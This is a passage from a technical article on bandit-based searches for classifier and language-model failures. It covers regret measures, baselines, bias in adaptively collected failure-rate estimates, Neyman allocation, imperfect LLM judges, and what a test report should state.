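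In the first comparison, all the bandit rules used the same regions. On three of the datasets, the Bandit for Unknown Unknowns had lower regret than random choice, greedy, epsilon-greedy, UCB1 and several rules designed for rewards that change over time. On the Amazon reviews, discounted UCB with ρ = 0.5 did slightly better. If there were at least five regions, that version amounts to giving each region equal turns, so it may have done better without learning anything.

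The failures in the Amazon reviews also arose differently from those in the other datasets. For the film sentences and the images, Lakkaraju and colleagues removed particular groups from the training data, which practically guarantees that failures will cluster. The review classifier was trained on electronics reviews and then tested on book reviews. That is closer to what happens in practice, so it is a little worrying that the bandit's advantage over other rules disappeared there, though one dataset is not conclusive.

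They then compared the whole method, regions and bandit together, with four ways of choosing inputs that don't use regions: random sampling, labelling the least confident predictions first, and two methods that label the inputs least similar to the training data. Their method had the lowest regret on all four datasets even though, unlike the similarity methods, it had no access to the training data.

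Those results are for decision trees. The appendix repeats the full comparison with logistic regression for the images, a random forest and a support vector machine for the film sentences, and a neural network with five hidden layers for the reviews. Using different models for each dataset shows some breadth, but makes it hard to separate the effect of the model from that of the data. The results are also plotted as regret curves, with no table of the failures found, so a tester can't read off how many extra failures the method finds.

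### What regret leaves out

In a fixed pool, the best arm can run out of examples, and an example passed over can still be labeled later. The usual calculation of regret assumes that neither can happen.

For the earlier five-region example with 200 labels, the table compares the informed policy with random sampling and with a search that wastes 100 labels in region A before using the rest in region E.

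| Search | Failures found | Regret if region E never ran out | Regret against the informed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed policy | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| 100 labels in A, then 100 in E | 40.5 | 39.5 | 9.5 |
| Random sampling | 4.4 | 75.6 | 45.6 |

The usual calculation, in the third column, sets a target of 80 failures even though 200 labels can find only 50 on average in this pool. It therefore assigns the informed policy a regret of 30 for failures that don't exist. It also makes the wasteful search look only a third worse than the best possible one.

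Comparing totals with the informed policy, as in the last column, fixes this, but a low regret can still come from a large budget rather than a good search. In the example, random sampling's regret rises from 46 at 200 labels to 108 at 1,000, then falls to 17 at 9,000 and to zero when the tester has labelled everything. When the budget is 20% of the pool, as in Lakkaraju and colleagues' experiments, no search can find more than five times as many failures as random sampling finds on average.

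Regret also doesn't show what share of the possible failures a search found. A regret of ten could mean that the search found 40 failures out of a possible 50, or none out of ten.

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's percentage of the best possible total is easier to interpret, but it too flatters everyone at large budgets. Uniform allocation scored 81% at 700 runs without learning anything. A fairer measure is the share of the possible gain that a search achieves:

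$$\frac{\text{found by the search} - \text{found by random sampling}}{\text{best possible} - \text{found by random sampling}}$$

Contextual Thompson sampling achieved 82% of the possible gain at 50 runs, 84% at 300 and 98% at 700. On this measure, uniform allocation's 81% at 700 runs becomes slightly less than zero, and the wasteful search in the five-region example gets 79%. Calculating the measure requires the true verdict on every input, so it can be used in experiments on labelled benchmarks but not in a live search.

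### Low confidence as a baseline

Beating random sampling isn't enough to show that a bandit has learned anything from its labels. Suppose a calibrated classifier has an average confidence of 90% over a pool restricted to predictions above 65%. Random sampling finds failures on 10% of inputs. A tester who starts with the inputs between 65% and 70% finds failures on about a third of them, without dividing the pool into regions or updating on labels. A bandit whose regions depend partly on confidence could beat random sampling just by using labels to find these same inputs, which the tester found from the confidence scores alone.

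This baseline also needs little extra computation. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a replication study on language models for code, notes that uncertainty measures based on predicted probabilities take almost none once the model has produced its outputs. The study also found that strategies aimed at failures find them earlier than sampling for variety does, with diminishing returns as the budget grows.

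Lakkaraju and colleagues' method beat the low-confidence ranking, but this may have been easy because their main classifier was a decision tree. A decision tree gives the same confidence to every input that reaches the same leaf, so the ranking contains many ties.

Later results are less favourable. When Bansal and Weld tested Lakkaraju and colleagues' bandit against their own coverage search, the bandit also scored below this baseline on coverage, which it wasn't designed to maximise. In their retest, Maurer and Bennette reported the ratio of actual to expected errors, which can be used to compare the number of failures found. On the animal images, the bandit and the low-confidence ranking had the same median ratio. The ranking labels the inputs on which a calibrated model would make the most errors, so if the ratios are equal, it must have found more failures. For example, at a ratio of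 1.5, 100 inputs with an average confidence of 70% would contain 45 failures, but 100 with an average of 85% would contain only 22 or 23. The two methods also had similar ratios on both sets of film sentences, which suggests that the ranking found more failures there too.

The bandit would have found failures where the model was more confident, which a tester looking for unknown unknowns may well prefer. But the ranking would have found more failures on at least three of the four datasets.

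Two more baselines show where a gain comes from. Giving the regions equal turns shows how much the division into regions achieves without any learning. A greedy or epsilon-greedy rule shows how much simple learning achieves without carefully accounting for uncertainty, and in the airline replay it achieved nearly all of the gain at 50 runs. Where a model gives no usable confidence, another easily computed ranking should replace it. Prompt length, for example, did surprisingly well on Gemma.

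### Bandits in software testing

Software testers have run similar searches for faults in ordinary programs. Adaptive partition testing adjusts the chance of selecting each group of test inputs as results come in. *Adaptive Partition Testing* (Sun, Dai and colleagues, 2018) proposes one version based on a Markov chain and another based on rewards and punishments. On ten faulty versions of three large open-source programs, both detected faults more effectively than partition testing without feedback. They also beat dynamic random testing, an earlier adaptive method.

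*Adaptive and random partition software testing* (2014) reports a similar result for seven real programs. A strategy combining adaptive and random partition testing needed fewer tests to find and remove a given number of defects than either purely random or purely partition-based testing. Once a programmer fixes a fault, the group that exposed it fails less often, so a search can't raise its score by finding the same fault again. Tests of AI agents could use a similar measure by counting each known fault once.

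*Dynamic random testing technique and experimental evaluation* (2019) found that the size of the adjustments and the way the tests were grouped noticeably affected how well dynamic random testing worked, but the starting probabilities made little difference.

The largest experiment gives a more sobering result. Luo, Herrera and colleagues (2023), in *Make out like a (Multi-Armed) Bandit*, applied Thompson sampling to *fuzzing*, in which a tool runs a program on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs in the hope of triggering a bug. The tool has to keep choosing which stored input to alter next. Their scheduler works roughly as follows:

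1. Treat each small part of the program's code as an arm, starting at Beta(1, 1).
2. Draw a value for every arm and multiply it by a factor that favours rarely reached code. Without this factor the search tends to return to the same few inputs.
3. Alter the best stored input that reaches the winning part of the code, and run the program on the result.
4. For every part of the code that the run reached, add 1 to a if the program did something new and to b if it didn't.

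They ran each tool for 72 hours per target and repeated everything ten times. The best of their three versions found 477 bugs, counting a bug once for each repetition that found it. The default schedule of AFL++, a leading fuzzer, found 472, which is half a bug fewer per repetition. The other two versions found 468 each. The differences were larger on some individual targets but cancelled out in the totals. On a target that reads image metadata, the best version found 30 bugs and the default schedule found 19, while on a library for PNG images the best version found 18 and the default schedule found 29.

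The bandit may have learned something despite the small gain, because it was compared with the AFL++ schedule rather than with random sampling. That schedule already accounts for how often the tool has used each input, and its heuristics draw on years of experiments. Like the ten-point gap between contextual Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy in the airline replay, the result suggests that a sophisticated bandit rule may add little to a good simple one.

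Slow decisions also hurt fuzzing. Luo and colleagues found that another learning scheduler had more than twice the overhead of AFL++'s ordinary one and did not improve the results. Decision time matters little to a tester who pays for expert labels, because computing the next choice takes far less time than an expert needs to label it.

### Gain against budget, arms and spread

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury varied only the budget, and the gain shrank steadily as the budget grew. The effect of the number of arms is harder to judge. Ji and colleagues' largest gain came with 1,000 classes and their smallest gains with 10 and 14, but these datasets also differ in how much the failure rates vary between classes. Random sampling also places very few labels in each class when there are many classes, which makes it a weaker baseline for the bandit to beat.

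The gains in the table aren't directly comparable, because each study measures success differently.

| Experiment | Budget | Arms | Spread of failure rates | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 50 runs | 6% of recorded runs | 70 | Wide: 24 scenarios with no failures, average rate about 42% | 3.5 times the uniform total |
| Same, 300 runs | 36% | 70 | Same | 2.4 times |
| Same, 700 runs | 85% | 70 | Same | 1.2 times |
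| *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Qwen | 10% of clean prompts | None: one ranking of 4,923 prompts | 41% in the top tenth, 16% on average | 2.5 times random |
| Ji and colleagues, ImageNet | As many labels as needed | 1,000 | Probably wide | About a tenth of the labels |
| Same, CIFAR-100 | As many as needed | 100 | Wide | About a third of the labels |
| Same, SVHN | As many as needed | 10 | Narrow | 9% fewer labels |
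| Same, DBpedia | As many as needed | 14 | Average rate only 1% | None: 45% more labels |
| Lakkaraju and colleagues | 20% of confident predictions | Regions from Descriptive Space Partitioning | Clustered by design in three of four datasets | Lower regret than random, shown only as curves |
| Luo and colleagues | 72 hours per target | One per part of the code | Unknown | 1% more bugs than the default schedule |

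## What the collected labels say about failure rates

After a search, someone will probably want to estimate a failure rate from the labels. In the five-region example, the simple search (ten labels per region, then the observed ranking) finds about 47 failures with 200 labels if the ranking is right. About 24% of the labelled inputs fail, compared with 2.2% of the pool. The rates differ so much because half of the labels went to region E, which holds 1% of the inputs.

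### Weighting each region by its size

The pool's failure rate is the average of the regions' rates, weighted by size. The tester can therefore estimate it with

$$\hat p = \sum_r w_r\, \hat p_r$$

where w<sub>r</sub> is region r's share of the pool and p̂<sub>r</sub> is its observed failure rate. A typical search gives these results:

| Region | Share of pool | Labels | Failures | Observed rate | 95% upper limit | Most it could add to the pool's rate |
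|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10 | 0 | 0% | 26% | 10.4 points |
| B | 30% | 10 | 0 | 0% | 26% | 7.8 points |
| C | 20% | 10 | 0 | 0% | 26% | 5.2 points |
| D | 9% | 70 | 7 | 10% | 18% | 1.6 points |
| E | 1% | 100 | 40 | 40% | 40% | 0.4 points |

The weighted estimate is 0.09 × 10% + 0.01 × 40% = 1.3%, which is far better than 24% but still too low. About 70% of searches find no failures in regions A, B or C. When a search finds one failure in region A, that region's observed rate rises to 10% and the estimate for the pool rises to 5.3%. With fixed numbers of labels, the estimates would average 2.2%, but the estimate from a single search is unlikely to be close to that.

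The upper limits show how little the search has learned about the large regions. If the model fails on a share p of a region, the chance of n clean labels in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the limit

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

which is 26% for ten labels. (KL-UCB's bound for a clean region has the same form, with one over the total number of labels in place of 0.05.) Region A could therefore contain about 1,000 failures instead of its actual 20, and the failure rate of the whole pool could be nearly 12%. Leaving region A early was a sensible way to find failures, but it didn't show that the region is safe. Getting the limit down to 5% takes 59 clean labels, and getting it down to 1% takes 299.

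This limit holds even though the search algorithm determined when to leave the region. If the model fails on more than 26% of a region's inputs, the chance that the first ten labels are all clean is less than 5%, whatever the tester would have done next. With several clean regions, the chance that at least one limit is wrong is higher. To be 95% sure that the limits for A, B and C all hold, the tester could replace 0.05 with 0.05/3, which raises each limit to 34%.

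### Why averages from a bandit are biased

The observed rates have another problem, which also affects regions where the search found failures. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, give a small example that fits regions D and E. The tester labels one input in each, then gives a third label to the region with the higher observed rate, or to region E if they tie. Region D, with a true rate of 10%, can end up in three ways:

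- Its first label finds a failure and region E's doesn't (6% of the time). Region D gets the third label, and its observed rate falls from 100% to 55% on average.
- Both first labels find failures (4%). Region E gets the third label, so region D stays at 100%.
- Its first label is clean (90%). Region D stays at 0%.

The average observed rate is 0.06 × 55% + 0.04 × 100% = 7.3%, not 10%. When early labels overstate a region's failure rate, the region gets more labels, which pull the estimate back towards the true rate, but an early underestimate never gets corrected. The same happens in the simple search when region D's first ten labels are all clean. If that search is simplified so that only the second-ranked region gets the last 60 labels, region D's observed rate averages about 7.6%.

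Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give the general formula. For a region that the tester picks in advance, the bias is

$$-\frac{\text{Cov}(\hat p_r, n_r)}{\text{E}[n_r]}$$

so the average comes out too low whenever a higher observed rate goes with more labels. Greedy, epsilon-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling all behave this way.

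Two other habits push the estimate up. One is stopping at the first failure. A tester who does this in region D and reports failures divided by labels will report 26% on average. The other is choosing what to report after seeing the results. If 20 regions all fail at 5% and each gets ten labels, the highest observed rate among them averages about 21%. Shin and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a bandit's averages are always too low. The region a report highlights is usually the one with the highest observed rate, and that rate may well be too high.

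Labelling a whole region removes all of these biases. The tester labelled every input in region E, so its 40% failure rate is exact.

### What a posterior can and cannot fix

A tester who has kept a Beta posterior for each region doesn't need to correct it for how the search chose its labels. The choice of region depends only on results already seen. Given those results, the choice is equally likely whatever the true failure rates are, so it cancels out of Bayes' rule. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) relies on this property and contrasts it with ordinary confidence intervals that assume a sample size fixed in advance.

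However, the accuracy of the posterior depends on the model, including the prior. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, ten clean labels each leave regions A, B and C with an expected failure rate of 8.3%, and the estimate for the pool is 8.9%. With the more cautious Beta(1, 19), the pool estimate is 4.2%. Both pool estimates are well above the true 2.2%, and the difference between them comes almost entirely from the prior, because A, B and C make up 90% of the pool and have only 30 labels in total. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) makes the related point that Bayesian estimates can have poor properties over repeated experiments. It seems wise to report the estimate under at least two priors.

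### Recording the selection probabilities

Another approach needs no prior, but the tester has to record how likely each choice was. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, worked it out for a fixed pool from which labelled inputs disappear. Let q<sub>t</sub> be the probability with which the search picked input t, and let y<sub>t</sub> be 1 if that input was a failure and 0 otherwise. Each label then gives its own estimate of the number of failures in the pool:

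$$\text{failures already found} + \frac{y_t}{q_t}$$

Every remaining failure has a chance q of being picked and counts as 1/q if it is, so it contributes exactly 1 on average. The tester averages these estimates over all the labels and divides by the size of the pool. Farquhar and colleagues also give a version with more even weights, whose estimates generally vary less.

The method requires every unlabelled input to have some chance of selection. Greedy and UCB rules give most inputs no chance, so they need added randomness. Thompson sampling is already random, but the tester has to calculate each input's probability of selection, for instance by repeating the draws many times.

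Small probabilities can make the estimate very noisy even when they aren't zero. After the first 50 labels in the five-region example, Thompson sampling chose region A with a probability of 1.3%. Region A still has 3,990 unlabelled inputs, so a failure found there would count as about 307,000 failures in a pool of 10,000. Averaged over the remaining 150 labels, that one failure would raise the estimated failure rate by about 20 percentage points. The estimate is right on average only because many searches that come out slightly too low balance a few that come out far too high.

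Hadad and colleagues show that this problem persists in long experiments. They simulated two identical options over a million steps, with 90% of the second half going to whichever had looked better in the first. The plain average was too low. Weighting by the selection probabilities removed the bias but gave the estimate an irregular distribution, which makes the usual confidence intervals unreliable. They instead give less weight to steps where the option was unlikely to be selected. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) takes a similar approach for bandits whose selection probabilities shrink towards zero. The more aggressively the bandit exploits, the less weight the method gives to later data. The guarantees for these methods are for large samples, and a search with 200 labels may be too short for them to apply.

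A simpler precaution is to keep the probabilities from getting small. If the tester picks from the whole pool at random 20% of the time, a failure in region A raises the estimate by about 3 points instead of 20.

*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) combines these precautions. It estimates how people of different ages rate the politeness of a text, using a language model's ratings and a small number of human ones. The method starts with a random sample, then sends more of the human labels to groups for which the model seems least accurate, while always mixing in some uniform sampling. People aged 50 and over got 12.2 labels on average instead of 9.2, and the error for that group fell from 13.6 to 11.2 points, but the average error over all age groups rose slightly, from 6.4 to 7.1 points. The confidence intervals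 still contained the true value about 93% of the time, although there were only 20 trials.

### Reserving a random sample

For most testers, the easiest solution is to set aside part of the budget for a plain random sample. If 60 of the 200 labels go to the sample, it contains 1.3 failures on average, and its estimate of the pool's failure rate is imprecise, with a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. But even a sample with no failures, which occurs about a quarter of the time, gives an upper bound of 4.9% on the failure rate, compared with nearly 12% from the search alone.

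The tester loses only about five of the 47 failures here, because the last 60 labels of the simple search would have gone to region D and found six. If the random sample comes first, its results can also guide the search. The tester has to fix the sample's size in advance and leave the later labels out of the estimate.

The same idea works for a single region. After the search ends, a tester who wants to report region D as a weak spot can draw a fresh random sample from it. The new labels didn't affect the choice of region D, so their failure rate is a fair estimate for the inputs that remain. Nie and colleagues also compare their correction with using held-out data.

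### Choosing labels in order to measure

If the main goal is to estimate the failure rate accurately, the labels should be allocated differently from the start. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury note that spreading the budget over more scenarios can be the best way to estimate average accuracy, while concentrating it helps find failures.

*Neyman allocation*, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives the most precise estimate for the whole pool. The number of labels in a region is proportional to

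$$N_r\, \sigma_r, \qquad \sigma_r = \sqrt{p_r(1 - p_r)}$$

where N<sub>r</sub> is the region's size and σ<sub>r</sub> is the standard deviation of its outcomes. A region deserves more labels if it is large or if its outcomes vary a lot. One in which the model always fails needs only a single label, though it would be the best possible place to look for failures.

| Allocation of 200 labels | A | B | C | D | E | Failures found | Standard error for the pool |
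|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (on average) | 80 | 60 | 40 | 18 | 2 | 4.4 | 1.04 points |
| Proportional | 80 | 60 | 40 | 18 | 2 | 4.4 | 0.98 points |
| Neyman | 48 | 51 | 47 | 46 | 8 | 9.5 | 0.83 points |
| Simple search, right ranking | 10 | 10 | 10 | 70 | 100 | 47 | 1.6 points |

The search finds five times as many failures as Neyman allocation, but its standard error is almost twice as large. As a measurement of the pool, its 200 labels are worth about 84 random ones. (The last row treats the numbers of labels as fixed, which flatters the search a little.)

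A tester who wants to estimate each region's failure rate needs a different allocation. Ji and colleagues show that the number of labels should then grow with the square root of a region's size, which in the example would give region E 32 labels instead of eight. They treat this as a separate task from finding the weakest class and use the expected drop in uncertainty as its reward. On this task, adaptive labelling helped less than a prior based on the model's confidence. With 2,000 labels on ImageNet, the prior cut the error in the estimated class accuracies from 29.4 to 13.2 points, and adaptive selection brought no further improvement. With 20 labels on SVHN, the prior cut the error from 13.7 to 5.1 points, and adaptive selection cut it further to 3.4.

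The obstacle to Neyman allocation is that the tester doesn't know σ<sub>r</sub>. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, a study from May 2026, estimate it with a smaller, cheaper model:

1. The small model answers every question ten times.
2. The tester divides the questions into five groups by how much the ten answers differ in meaning. Questions with ten matching answers form one group.
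3. In each group, the average share of answers that agree with the most common one serves as a stand-in for p<sub>r</sub> in the formula for σ<sub>r</sub>.
4. The tester adds 0.75 to each estimated σ<sub>r</sub>, allocates the labels, and weights the results by group size.

With 70 labels, the squared error was up to 28% lower than with uniform random sampling, so the standard error was up to about 15% smaller. Reaching the same precision took 15% to 28% fewer labels on four benchmarks, and 22.9% fewer on average. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, evaluating GPT-5.4 took 22 labels instead of 30.

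These gains are small compared with those in the searches for failures, and there was little room for improvement. In one set of tests, the method's squared error averaged 83.7% of that of random sampling, and an allocation based on the true standard deviations lowered this only to 82.8%. The added 0.75 also limits how much sampling rates can differ between groups. Since σ<sub>r</sub> can't exceed 0.5, no group's rate can be more than 1.67 times another's. Liu and colleagues also tried Farquhar and colleagues' weights, which failed to beat random sampling because some questions that looked easy based on the small model's output were hard for the large one. The experiments used only questions with answers that a program can check, so open-ended tasks remain untested.

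Kher and colleagues study agents and chatbots whose results vary from run to run. They ask how many prompts in a benchmark have a pass rate above a threshold such as 90%. Each prompt is an arm, and the reward for a run is the expected reduction in the variance of that count. The runs therefore go to prompts whose pass rates might be on either side of the threshold. A prompt that has failed ten times out of ten gets no more runs, whereas a search for failures would keep running it.

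On two agent benchmarks, ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) and GAIA (questions that require web searches), a greedy version of this rule needed 43% to 44% fewer runs than taking the prompts in turn. The samples were small, with 15 ALFWorld tasks and 27 GAIA questions. A single run on GAIA passed 17 of the 27 questions, but after repeated runs, the most likely number of questions with a pass rate above 90% was six.

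On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful prompts, the adaptive rules had no clear advantage at a threshold of 95%. The model refused nearly all the prompts nearly every time, and any rule needs many runs to confirm refusal rates that high. Starting from Beta(1, 1), it takes 58 refusals in a row to be 95% sure that a prompt's refusal rate is above 95%, but only 13 to be as sure that it is above 80%. At thresholds of 80% or lower, the greedy rule used 54% to 84% fewer runs because it could quickly move on to the few doubtful prompts. Those prompts mattered because at least one of them almost never led to a refusal.

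### When the oracle makes mistakes

Everything so far assumes that the labels are correct. If the oracle catches a share s of the real failures and raises a false alarm on a share f of the correct outputs, a region with failure rate p will show a rate of

$$s\,p + f\,(1 - p)$$

When failures are rare, almost all outputs are correct, so even a low false-alarm rate can swamp the real failures. Consider two new regions, F and G:

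| | Region F | Region G |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 1% | 4% |
| Failures that the oracle catches | 90% | 90% |
| False alarms on correct outputs | 5% | 1% |
| Observed failure rate | 5.9% | 4.6% |
| Real failures found per 100 labels | 0.9 | 3.6 |

A bandit would favour region F and find a quarter as many real failures as it would in region G. More labels would only make it favour F more strongly. Any search for high observed failure rates will also favour regions where the oracle wrongly reports failures.

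If the tester knows the error rates, a standard correction recovers the true rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states it for failure rates:

$$p = \frac{\text{observed rate} - f}{s - f}$$

This gives 1% for region F and 4% for region G. In practice the tester has to estimate s and f by comparing the oracle's verdicts with trusted ones on a calibration set. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides confidence intervals that include the uncertainty in these estimates. Its formula implies that when failures are rare, nearly all of the calibration labels should go to outputs that are truly correct, because the false-alarm rate matters most. For region F, 100 such labels would still leave a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points on a failure rate of 1%.

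*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether two reviewers had made the same criticism of a paper. The judge correctly identified 87.1% of the matching pairs and 96.8% of the non-matching pairs. With those error rates, the correction leaves an observed rate of 20% almost unchanged but lowers an observed rate of 5% to about 2.1%.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the calibration set has a different mix of right and wrong outputs from the data under test. This helps because a search produces an unusual mix. But the correction requires the oracle to have the same error rates everywhere, which is not true of regions F and G. If the tester used the average false-alarm rate of 3% for both, the corrected rates would be 3.3% for F and 1.8% for G, which are still in the wrong order.

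Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that judges do vary this much, as measured by Youden's J, which equals s − f and is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. When Mistral Large graded answers from Gemma 3 12B, J was 0.40 in mathematics and 0.09 in biology. Sharing one calibration between two models could produce a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs before sharing a calibration, but says that similar values aren't enough. Regions F and G illustrate why, with J values of 0.85 and 0.89 that few calibration sets could tell apart.

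The remedy that takes the least extra labeling is to check every flagged failure a second time with a more reliable oracle, and reward the search only for confirmed failures. In region F, this adds about six verdicts per 100 labels. If the second verdicts are right, the observed rates become 0.9% in region F and 3.6% in region G, and the search directs more labels to region G. Using the same judge model for the second check helps less, because it may well repeat its mistake.

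The tester needs trusted verdicts on a random sample of the outputs that passed, because second checks don't reveal the failures that the oracle missed. Missed failures also raise the upper limit on the failure rate in clean regions. Ten clean verdicts limit the rate to 26% if the oracle catches every failure and to 29% if it catches 90%. If it catches only 20%, they set no limit. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge with about that catch rate, which checked a deployed agent's conversations, and concludes that a judged failure rate of 0% can't be used to infer the true rate without independent human labels.

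A poor enough judge is not worth using. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) tested a method that uses 100 human labels and 10,000 labels from a simulated judge to certify that a model's failure rate is acceptably low. The method kept wrongful certifications below 5% however many false alarms the judge raised. But once the judge flagged half of the correct outputs as failures, the method was no better at recognising good models than a test without the judge.

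### What to report

Someone who reads about a search without seeing the data needs enough detail to tell its yield from the model's failure rate. A report should state:

- **The pool and the regions.** How many inputs each region holds, and how the tester drew the boundaries. If any boundary moved after the first label, the report should say so.
- **The search.** The reward, the selection rule, any prior, the budget, and the reason for stopping. If the rule was random, the selection probabilities belong in the published data.
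- **Results for every region.** The labels, failures and upper limit, including for regions with no failures. "No failures in ten labels, so up to 26%" is much more informative than "no failures found".
- **The yield.** The number of failures found and, if possible, how many different faults they represent, next to the number that a random sample of the same size would be expected to find.
- **The pool's failure rate.** An estimate with an interval from a random sample or from recorded selection probabilities. If the tester has neither, the report should give no overall rate.
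- **Regions singled out afterwards.** Whether the tester confirmed their failure rates with fresh labels.
- **The oracle.** Who or what gave the verdicts, how often it missed failures and raised false alarms, how many trusted labels those figures rest on, and whether they differ between regions.
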